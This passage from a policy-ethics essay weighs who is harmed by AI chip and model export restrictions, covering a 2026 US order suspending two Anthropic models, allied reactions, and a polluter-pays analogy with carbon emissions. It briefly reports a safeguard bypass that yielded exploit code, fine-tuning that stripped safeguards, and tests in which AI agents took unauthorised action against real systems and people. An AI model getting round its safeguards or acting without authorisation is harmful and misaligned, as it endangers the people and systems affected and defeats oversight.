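The law also mostly favours the restricting state. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), by the law student Shivam Kumar in Völkerrechtsblog, explains that states have a recognised right to control their exports and that world trade rules contain a broad exception for national security. A World Trade Organization panel has held that a government is not the sole judge of when the exception applies, but no panel has yet ruled on AI chips. It is easier to defend the narrower expectation that a government will not overturn its published position without warning. Data-centre owners in Johor who relied on American opinions that renting out computing was not an export have such a claim, unlike a company that merely hoped to buy chips one day.

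Human rights law offers another basis. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty that some 170 states have ratified, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interprets the article in *General comment No. 25* (2020). Under this interpretation, states must not interfere with the right without justification, must ensure access to applications that are critical to health, and should share the benefits of science, particularly with developing countries. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) relies on the same treaty to argue that closing the gap in AI is a duty of international cooperation, not charity.

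The committee does allow a state to restrict the right by law for the general welfare, if the state chooses the least restrictive means that would work and the burden does not outweigh the benefit. It also presumes strongly against backward steps, which helps hospitals that already use a model more than a country that never had one. But whether the burden outweighs the benefit depends on whose benefit counts. Country M's $1 billion cost is less than the $5.2 billion that the added safety is worth to both countries together, but more than the $200 million it is worth to M. The committee leaves open whether a state may weigh its own citizens' safety against a burden on foreigners.

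The right to the benefits of science is hard to use as a claim to chips, mainly because it is not a right to any particular product. If a clinic already reads scans well with an open model, it enjoys the benefit, and its government cannot use the right to demand 50,000 H100s for it. The committee asks for "adequate" and affordable access, and it also wants states to act together against dangerous technologies. There is also a legal obstacle, since the United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. The right is more useful for protecting essential uses such as medicine, and for making the restricting state explain why a milder rule would not be enough.

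The right to development, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1986, is broader. Kumar argues that countries cannot chart their own economic futures if one state rations the computing that modern development needs. But development also needs capital, fertiliser, ports and engineers, and a right to another state's chips would seem to imply a right to all of these. The declaration is also not a treaty, and the United States cast the only vote against it. Kumar concedes that it has not prevented arrangements that effectively cancel the right. His more modest demands are that the restricting state publish its reasons for classifying countries, let them help set the criteria, and offer some kind of review. These are easier to derive from such a general right than a claim to hardware is.

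In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge argues that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing rules that leave them worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. He deliberately sets a low standard of justice, under which the rules must fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He rejects past improvement as a defence, arguing that American slaves' claim to freedom would have been no weaker even if they had been better fed with every decade up to 1845. A country that never had chips, and had no right to them, could therefore be harmed if the rules excluding it foreseeably left its people in severe and avoidable poverty. Few chip restrictions would meet that condition. Lower profits in Johor certainly wouldn't, but a rule that kept poor clinics from the only diagnostic tool they could afford might.

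Patten objects that Pogge's argument depends on what "just" means. It could mean that the rules themselves are fair, for example that they set the same tariffs for everyone. The harm is then the difference between what happens under the actual rules and what would happen under fair ones. Patten imagines that 18 million people a year die of poverty under the actual rules and that only 2 million would die under fair ones, in which case the actual rules would cause 16 million deaths a year. He does not find a figure that high credible, because much poverty has domestic causes that fair trade rules would not remove.

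Alternatively, "just" could mean that nobody is avoidably poor. By that definition, rich countries harm the poor whenever they could set up an arrangement that would help them but do not. Patten objects that this only relabels aid as the avoidance of harm, so people who doubt they have a strong duty to help have no reason to accept it. The definition also leaves out the duties of rich people in poor countries, who may be able to end the poverty around them through domestic reforms.

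For chip restrictions, the version based on fair rules is more useful. The November 2026 rule requires Malaysian companies to get chip licences but generally exempts American ones. If a rule that treated both countries' companies alike would protect the world just as well and cost Country M $700 million a year instead of $1 billion, then $300 million of M's cost comes from the rule's unfairness. M can call that amount harm without claiming a right to every chip it wants. The other $700 million is the cost of a fair restriction, and M needs a different argument if it wants someone else to pay it. The two governments would probably disagree about which rule is fair, since the restricting state has reason to think its own companies are easier to supervise.

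### When other countries race ahead

Suppose a restriction leaves a country's hospitals, schools and wages as they are while other countries use AI to become much richer. The country is not harmed on the temporal account, or on the non-comparative account unless it was already badly off. On the counterfactual account, its loss is the difference between how it fares and how it would have fared under a different policy, however its neighbours do. If its average income stays at 100 but would have reached 120 without the restriction, it has lost 20. If its neighbours have meanwhile reached 130, the income gap is 30, but 10 of that would have opened anyway.

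Much of today's gap in AI has causes other than export rules. Effoduh and colleagues cite estimates that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and that about 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022. Chip restrictions did not cause the electricity shortage, but they could make the AI gap harder to close once people have power.

A country often cannot keep its position while others advance. A software company in Jakarta that works as fast as it did last year will lose customers if its competitors abroad now work twice as fast and charge less. A bank with last year's defences is less safe against attackers with this year's models. In both cases other people's progress makes the country worse off than it was before, so it is harmed even on the temporal account. The restriction is responsible for that harm only if the company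 or the bank would otherwise have had the better tools.

Falling behind can also weaken a country's bargaining position. The Cairo Review compares reliance on hosted models with Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which the United States has reportedly used as leverage in negotiations. A government whose offices and hospitals depend on a foreign model may give way in an unrelated dispute because it fears losing access, even if nobody cuts it off.

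A gap that has no such effects is hard to describe as harm. If the restricting state closed the gap by holding back its own companies, the excluded country would have no more than it has now. It could still object that the rules distribute the gains from AI unfairly. James's argument about trade supports that complaint, and the UN committee objects to widening the gap in knowledge and power between states. But that complaint supports a claim to a share of the gains rather than to compensation for a loss.

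## Refusing to sell, forbidding others to sell, and cutting off access

The accounts of harm in the previous section look only at the people who lose something. It also matters what the other side did. A shopkeeper who refuses to serve a customer and a neighbour who blocks the shop door both leave the customer with nothing, but only the neighbour has interfered in somebody else's sale. Restrictions on AI involve at least four different acts:

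- *A firm declines to sell.* Earlier in 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
- *A state forbids its own firms to sell.* The US Commerce Department does this by public rule and by private letter. Nvidia received such letters about exports to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).
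- *A state forbids foreign firms to sell goods made with its technology.* American rules cover AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.
- *A supplier cuts off access on which others rely.* Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, under orders from its government.

### Doing, allowing and withdrawing

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagines rescuers racing to save five people from the tide. If they have no time to save everyone, they may leave one person elsewhere to die. But they may not drive over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies in either case. Foot argues that driving over the person starts a new fatal sequence, while leaving someone behind allows an existing one to continue.

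A firm that declines to sell is like the rescuers who leave someone behind. A developer that won't offer its model to Thai hospitals doesn't make anyone in Thailand ill or otherwise interfere with them. It may still act wrongly, since people in grave need sometimes have a claim to help.

Foot points out that "allowing" can also mean removing an obstacle, as when someone pulls out a plug and allows the water to run away. Suppose a Brazilian bank uses a hosted model to find flaws in its software before attackers do. Whoever takes the model away removes an obstacle to the attackers, and so contributes more to a break-in than a company that never offered the bank a model. In a 1967 article, Foot also observes that someone can cause harm by doing nothing, rather than merely allow it. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and a supplier that stops supplying customers who have planned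 around it is in much the same position.

Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) discusses people who start to help and then stop. In one example, a boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, and the town floods when he walks away. In another, a worker seals a pipe leaking poison into the water supply and removes the seal a year later. McMahan thinks the boy lets people die but the worker kills them. Both removed protection they had provided themselves, but only the boy had to keep working to maintain it.

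Whether removing help kills someone or lets them die also depends on who provided the help. In another of McMahan's cases, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, then moves it to catch two other people. The firefighter lets the first person die, because it was his own net and it hadn't yet caught anyone. If somebody else had taken the net away, they would have killed the person who jumped.

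A hosted model works only while its owner keeps the servers running, so withdrawing it is like the boy taking his finger out of the dike. A developer that withdraws its own model therefore seems to stop helping its customers rather than harm them. But the customers pay for the service, and a watchman paid to guard the dike isn't as free to leave as the boy. If a government orders the withdrawal, the help also wasn't the government's to end, just as the net didn't belong to the passer-by. Chips that a customer has already installed need much less from their maker, so disabling them remotely would be more like removing the seal.

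### Preventing others from helping

Frances Kamm gives a reason to take this difference seriously in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996). She observes that when one person lets another die, the victim loses only the life he would have had with that person's help, whereas a victim of killing loses life he would have had without the killer's help. Suppose a lifeguard is about to throw a rope to a drowning child, but a bystander holds the lifeguard back. The child loses a rescue that required nothing from the bystander. By Kamm's test, holding the lifeguard back is much closer to killing than refusing to swim out would be.

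A government that forbids Nvidia to supply a Malaysian company is like the bystander, much as it was like the Joker in the golf clubs case. The company would also have paid for the chips, so the government blocks a sale that both sides wanted.

In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), which discusses rich countries' duties, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place *enabling* harm between doing and allowing it. A person who pushes a cart downhill into someone does harm, and one who merely watches it roll allows harm. A person who removes a rock that would have stopped the cart enables harm. Holding back a rescuer is similar, because it also removes something that would have prevented harm. In a study with Matthew Lindauer, Barry and Øverland found that people treat enabling as a separate case when they judge who should pay compensation. On this view, a state that blocks a sale to Country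 M owes more than a state that merely had nothing to offer, though perhaps less than one that destroyed chips M already owned.

A defender of export controls can reply that a state and its firms act as one, so Americans are deciding through their government not to sell, just as a single shopkeeper might. This reply has some merit, since Nvidia depends on American courts, universities and public research, and the American government has an authority over it that no bystander has over a lifeguard. That authority explains why Nvidia must obey, but it doesn't change what the buyer loses or the fact that a willing seller would have supplied the buyer. The reply also doesn't apply to foreign firms bound by the controls, such as TSMC.

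### How an American rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule, under which a chip that TSMC makes for a Malaysian buyer can need an American licence, is really a family of rules. Timewell (2026), a Japanese trade column, counts eleven types as of October 2026. Each depends on the technology that went into a product, the kind of product that came out, and its destination or user, as BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table. For an AI chip, the reasoning goes as follows:

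1. *Look for American technology behind the chip.* The chip may be the direct product of American software or technology that the rule specifies, such as a design program.
2. *If there is none, look at the factory.* It is enough if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of such technology. The Federal Register (2022) defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, and counts equipment involved at any stage, including testing. A single testing machine can therefore be enough.
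3. *Check the type of chip.* It has to be one that the rule covers, which for AI chips depends largely on the TPP thresholds.
4. *Check the destination and the buyer.* The rule applies only to those it lists.
5. *Check whether the sale needs a licence.* A chip that meets all these conditions is subject to American rules, but BIS notes that not every such sale needs a licence, and that some qualify for an exception.

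The direct product rule can apply even if the chip contains no American parts. A separate test, called *de minimis*, depends on the share of controlled American content in a foreign product. TSMC has strong reasons to comply with the direct product rule, since it needs American machines, spare parts and customers.

Some versions of the rule leave certain exports for other governments to control. BIS added new versions for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and according to Timewell they exempt shipments from Japan, while the rule for AI chips does not. Japan has its own export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands has required its own licences for some of ASML's machines since 2023. When the Dutch government refuses ASML a licence, it is restricting a Dutch firm, which can complain to a government accountable to Dutch voters.

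### Are the chips "ours to withhold"?

A state that restricts AI chips can't easily claim that it is only keeping what belongs to it, because the leading chips depend on American design, Taiwanese fabrication, Dutch lithography, German optics, Japanese chemicals and, in many cases, South Korean memory.

"Ours" is wrong as a claim about property, because the chip belongs to Nvidia or TSMC until a customer buys it, and the US government never owns it.

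The state might instead mean that nobody could make the chip without American technology. Even if that is true, nobody could make it without Dutch lithography or Taiwanese fabrication either. If an indispensable contribution gave a country the right to choose the buyers, the Netherlands could forbid an American hospital to buy a chip that Americans had designed, which few people in Washington would accept. A large contribution supports a large say in where the chips go, but not sole control.

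A more plausible argument is that American technology comes with conditions. A toolmaker can sell a machine on the understanding that the buyer won't use it to supply certain customers, and TSMC knew that American export law applied to its machines. But the United States tightened the conditions repeatedly from 2022, after TSMC had bought many of its machines. A working, installed machine is more like McMahan's sealed pipe than the dike. The comparison is imperfect because the machines need regular servicing, which their American makers could stop without claiming control over finished chips. In any case, the Malaysian buyer never agreed to the conditions. The United States can say it is declining to provide something when it withholds its own design work and servicing, but not when it blocks the sale of a Taiwanese chip.

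### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. *Fable 5* had strong safeguards and was open to the public. *Mythos 5* had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

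The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and the company's foreign employees. Legally, the letter required a licence for each of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

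According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. That weekend, more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

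The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, cutting off a Kenyan bank did almost nothing to protect anyone from this technique, and the case for making the bank bear the cost is very weak.

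The order was also legally new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it contradicted the BIS opinions on remote access that data-centre owners in Johor had relied on. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see a model's answers but never its weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The essay argues that this is probably not enough. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a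 foreigner in the United States as an export.

### The allies' reaction and the lifting of the order

Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in France a few days after the shutdown. The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to discrimination against trusted partners, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. The order had come just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains. French President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials saw the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026).

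Macron also looked for a way to obtain the models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). That would probably have helped France and Canada before Brazil or Kenya, which attended only as guests. The allies mainly complained that Washington had treated them like everyone else. Poor countries have a different complaint, because they have no claim to special trust and fewer alternatives when a service disappears.

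On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. A new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests, so ordinary users everywhere bore part of the burden of the settlement. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners, who waited longer than the American ones.

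The settlement was conditional. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. They also report that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had just seen the licence requirement imposed on Anthropic, which makes it harder to see the limit as simply the firm's own refusal to sell. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process. S&P Global (2026), which reports his testimony, adds that other departments had not reviewed the June order.

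### What customers had come to rely on

Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended access, so few customers can have depended on it heavily, and an older model could do much of the same work. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses that had already built Fable or Mythos into their operations stopped mid-task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that reliance could develop so fast because some companies' systems adopt the latest model automatically. Those companies then had to find every internal tool and automated agent that sent requests to either model.

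The shutdown probably damaged plans more than operations. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with American control of GPS, the satellite navigation system. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A country that can't afford to train its own frontier model needs cheaper protection, usually open models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and that open models attract them because no country can suddenly ban their use.

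The United States had encouraged this reliance. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Bertuzzi quotes, sought to ensure that "our allies are building on American technology". In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that someone who leads others to expect something, and has good reason to believe they will lose significantly if it doesn't happen, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. This can mean warning them in time, doing what they were led to expect, or compensating them.

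A government that fears an imminent attack can't always give a warning or keep the service running. That may excuse issuing the order suddenly, but it leaves compensation as the only one of Scanlon's remedies available. His argument helps customers who already had access and countries that the United States encouraged to rely on American models, but not a country that nobody encouraged to do so.

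The June order also served as a warning. A company that builds on an American model in 2027 can hardly say it didn't know the US government might cut off its access. But a warning helps only those who have an alternative. A clinic that can afford only one good diagnostic service will use it despite the risk, and relying on it gives the clinic little protection unless the supplier or the state has promised continued access.

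### The reply from the ethics of sanctions

Defenders of restrictions can also borrow an argument from the ethics of economic sanctions to morally support a state's legal right to control its exports. Nobody in Malaysia has a right to force an American to sell to them, and a government may stop its residents from supplying people who would use the goods to do serious wrong. The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends some sanctions in *Economic Statecraft* (2018) as a way to protect human rights, but insists that the harm to civilians needs its own justification.

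This is a good argument for refusing a buyer who would probably misuse the goods. If the Commerce Department has evidence that a data centre in Johor knowingly rents computing time to a Chinese weapons laboratory, it may refuse the licence, and the owner has little claim to compensation.

Most excluded buyers are not like that. Sanctions usually respond to wrongdoing, such as an invasion or the repression of a minority, whereas the chip licences for Thailand are meant to stop diversion. Joy Gordon's *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), written while UN sanctions were impoverishing Iraq, compares sanctions to a siege because they hurt ordinary people first. AI restrictions do far less damage, but they too burden people who have done nothing wrong. Even if the protection justifies the state in imposing that burden, the people who bear it may still have a claim to payment.

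A country's control over its territory is also a weak basis for rules about goods made elsewhere. In June 1982, the Reagan administration forbade European companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. The British and French governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and the United States withdrew the ban that November. The Europeans objected to American control over turbines made in Scotland, though they did not deny that Washington could control exports from American ports.

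A state can answer that it doesn't want its technology to contribute to wrongdoing, wherever the goods are made. That answer is reasonable if American engineers are servicing a factory that makes chips for a weapons laboratory, but far less convincing if the only American contribution to a Thai university's chips is a testing machine the factory bought ten years ago.

The territorial argument fits hosted models better, because a company that runs a model on servers in the United States is supplying the service from there. On that basis, Washington could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. But the June order cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries and applied it to every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose. A clinic in Nairobi that had paid for Fable and posed no threat could accept Washington's right to cut off its access and still ask why it should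 bear the loss.

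## Who created the risk: AI compared with historical carbon emissions

One reply to the clinic is the *polluter-pays principle*, under which those who caused a problem should bear the cost of dealing with it, in proportion to what they contributed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed an agreement on the principle in November 1974. According to the Blog of the APA (2021), which the American Philosophical Association publishes, it covered a mix of the costs of preventing, controlling and compensating for pollution.

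Philosophers have since debated the principle mainly in relation to climate change, where a few countries burned coal for generations before the rest industrialised. AI looks similar, because two countries build nearly all frontier models while people everywhere face the danger.

### The argument for climate

The American philosopher Henry Shue gave an influential version of the argument in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). It runs roughly as follows:

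1. The emissions of industrial countries are a main cause of global warming.
2. By emitting so much, these countries imposed costs on others without their consent and kept most of the gains.
3. Those who take an unfair advantage of others should later carry extra burdens, at least until they have cancelled the advantage.
4. Today's industrial countries can fairly be held to what earlier generations of their citizens did.
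5. They should therefore carry more than an equal share of the cost of dealing with climate change.

Some people object that industrialisation also helped poor countries by giving them medicines and machines. Shue answers that poor countries mostly had to pay for these. The Kenyan clinic also paid for Fable.

The economist Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, starts from the idea that every person has an equal claim to the atmosphere, wherever and whenever they live. A country's debt is then whatever it has emitted beyond its people's equal share:

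debt = its emissions − (its share of the world's people × the world's emissions).

A country's carbon debt can be measured as its emissions above an equal share per person. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026), an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, puts global emissions since 1850 at 2,651 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, including 542 billion from the United States. With 4 per cent of the world's people, the United States had an equal share of about 106 billion tonnes, so its debt is about 436 billion. China emitted 336 billion tonnes, less than the roughly 450 billion that its 17 per cent of the world's people would have been entitled to, so it has no debt. A full calculation would use each year's population instead of today's.

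### Three objections and the replies

The most common objection is that early emitters did not know they were causing harm. Most writers excuse emissions before about 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that someone who burned coal in 1900 was not even negligent.

Shue replies that making people pay is different from punishing them. A shop may ask a customer to pay for a vase she broke by accident without punishing her. The philosopher Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, adds that making ignorant emitters pay is less unfair if they benefited from their emissions. Ignorance also excuses less than people tend to assume. According to Friedlingstein et al. (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, 35 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions between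 1850 and 2024 occurred in 2000 or later.

Philosophers still disagree about older emissions. Axel Gosseries holds that emissions from before 1990 are morally unimportant for present duties. Duus-Otterstrom (2024) answers in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits* that people alive today may owe something because they benefit from those emissions, which is a different principle from polluter pays.

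Many early emitters are also dead, and charging their descendants seems to make innocent people pay. One answer is that a country outlives its citizens and keeps its debts along with its roads and universities. Germany made its last payment on debts from the First World War in 2010, when almost nobody who had fought in it was alive. Posner and Weisbach are skeptical of treating countries as people in this way, since many Americans descend from immigrants who arrived long after the country industrialized. One reply is that immigrants also use the roads and universities.

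The remaining objection is that emitters acted within their rights. Burning coal was legal, and everyone has to emit something to eat and keep warm. Shue distinguishes subsistence emissions, such as methane from a poor farmer's rice field, from luxury emissions. Caney would excuse polluters from paying if paying would push them below a decent standard of living. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, thinks this excuses poor people too readily, because it ignores whether they could easily have avoided the emissions. Neumayer's formula partly meets the objection by charging countries only for their excess emissions.

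None of this has settled the matter politically. The legal scholar Zahar, who calls the early industrialisers the "accused" countries, writes in *"Historical Responsibility" for Climate Change in Historical Perspective* that the dispute has severely hindered climate negotiations.

### What would count as emissions in AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. AI risk has no comparable unit, and the possible substitutes measure quite different things.

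*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to make a model. It is the substitute measure closest to capability, but the largest American developers no longer disclose the details needed to check it. The writer Dror Poleg, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

The *number of models* is easier to measure. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey, counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Many of these models could not cause a catastrophe, and the count gives a modest Korean language model the same weight as the strongest American one.

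*Computing capacity* shows who owns or hosts the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. But Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a country would pay under this measure even for chips used for tasks such as recommending videos. The result also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Chips that an American company runs in Johor count as Malaysian by location, although Malaysia has little say in how they are used.

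*Spending* has a similar weakness, because much of it goes to harmless products. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's figures for private investment. These leave out government money, which is a serious omission for China.

Measuring responsibility by *use* of AI would spread it most widely, and comparable national figures are scarce. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI output where customers use it, so that countries without their own AI companies can collect revenue. If the same measure were used to decide who caused the risk, those countries would have to pay instead.

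In the table below, cumulative fossil carbon emissions come from Friedlingstein et al., the total including deforestation and other land use comes from Evans, and this year's projection comes from *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide, 1850–2024 | 24% | 15% | EU 16%, India 4% |
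| Fossil and land-use carbon dioxide, 1850–2025 | 20% | 13% | EU 12%, Russia 7% |
| Fossil carbon dioxide, 2026 | 13% | 32% | India 8%, EU 6% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |
| AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% in total |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | |

The ranking of countries by carbon emissions depends on the period counted. The United States ranks first for total emissions since 1850, but China now emits more than twice as much each year. For AI, the United States ranks first on every measure in the table, but its figure ranges from less than twice China's to 23 times China's. If the two countries had to cover Country M's net loss of $800 million a year in proportion to their number of models, the United States would pay $500 million and China $300 million.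 China would pay about $98 million if the loss were divided by installed compute and only $33 million if it were divided by private investment, so China would prefer to use private investment and the United States would prefer number of models.

These rankings may not last either. Britain produced 62 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 1850, according to Friedlingstein et al., but the United States has had the largest cumulative total since 1917.

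Training compute, counted only for frontier models, seems to me the least bad substitute on this list, but it can go badly wrong because it ignores how careful each developer is. Suppose five developers use equal amounts of compute. Four each have a 0.25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the fifth, a careless one, has a 5 per cent chance. Adding these small chances gives a total of about 6 per cent. The careless developer accounts for five-sixths of the risk but would pay only a fifth of the bill. Regulators would need to adjust the charge for safeguards, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to do that precisely.

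### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming. The UN's climate panel estimated in 2021 that each thousand billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so America's 542 billion tonnes correspond to roughly a quarter of a degree. AI risk doesn't add up in this way, because a single strong model could make an engineered pandemic possible, while a thousand small translation models may add nothing to the danger. Lawmakers have therefore tended to set thresholds. Schwab and colleagues note that a Californian law of 2025 treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

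Neumayer's equal shares are hard to apply to AI, because the right to build a dangerous model can't be divided among eight billion people the way the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon can. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people and 72 per cent of its AI compute has far more than an equal share of a valuable resource. That may be unfair, but it doesn't show that the country caused 72 per cent of the risk.

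Carbon emissions have already done damage, whereas an AI catastrophe is only a possibility. But the OECD's principle also covers prevention, and the loss at issue here has already happened, which weakens a developer's argument that it owes nothing until something goes wrong. If a town bans new houses within 500 metres of a fireworks factory, a neighbour who can no longer build on her land has lost money even if the factory never explodes, and the factory is the obvious party to ask for compensation. An excluded country is in much the same position.

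American officials justify chip controls by pointing to the danger from China's armed forces. If a Chinese weapons laboratory is the source of the danger, the polluter-pays principle implies that China should compensate Malaysia for the cost of the controls, which nobody expects to happen. But the laboratory and the companies that create a powerful technology can both be responsible, the laboratory for what it does with the chips and the companies for dangers they could foresee, including misuse. The case for holding American companies responsible is strongest where the restriction responds to something they built, as it did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

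AI risk also has far *fewer contributors* than carbon emissions. Billions of people emit carbon, and each can say that their own emissions make no difference, but a frontier developer can't. Stanford HAI attributes 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. This makes the contributors easier to identify, but their fellow citizens harder to blame. Posner and Weisbach's objection to collective blame is therefore stronger for AI than for carbon, since most Americans have driven a car but very few have trained a frontier model.

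Developers also can't plead ignorance. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute each published accounts of their own tests in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Developers may not know which model will prove dangerous, or how, but they can't claim the danger was unforeseeable after publicly warning of it.

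The objection that the polluters are dead also does not apply to AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales grow at that rate, the past year accounts for 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 per cent, of all the computing power ever sold. The people who made the decisions are alive, and most still work in the industry.

Finally, *states are asked to pay for what firms do*. Climate politics has the same problem, since, as CCPI's *Historical Responsibility for the Climate Crisis* points out, fossil fuel companies account for a large share of historical emissions. In AI, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

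A state could pay excluded countries and recover the money through a levy on its frontier developers. The cost would then fall on those who contributed to the risk rather than, for example, on American taxpayers who have never used a chatbot. The state would still owe a share itself if it promoted risky development or chose not to regulate it when it could have. Because it wrote the restriction, it is also responsible for any cost that a better rule would have avoided.

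### Chip makers, investors, publishers and buyers

Frontier models could not exist without chip makers. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. But a company isn't to blame just because its product is necessary. If it were, the firms that supply data centres with electricity and concrete would owe money too. Knowledge of a particular danger does count against a chip maker, for example if it keeps supplying a distributor that it suspects of smuggling.

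*Investors* choose which developers grow, and those who fund a frontier company have usually heard its warnings about the risks. Some of these investors are in excluded countries. In September 2025 Anthropic named GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, among the investors in its latest funding round. Singapore's government therefore bears a small share of responsibility through GIC, but hardly enough to justify making it pay the whole cost of licences for Singaporean hospitals.

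*Publishers of open-weight models* are a harder case because they give away weights that anyone can alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which as few as ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safeguards. The researchers also did this to a closed model, through the service that lets customers adjust it. But a company can shut down that service, whereas a published model stays available. A publisher who skips safety tests therefore shares responsibility for misuse with whoever removes the safeguards.

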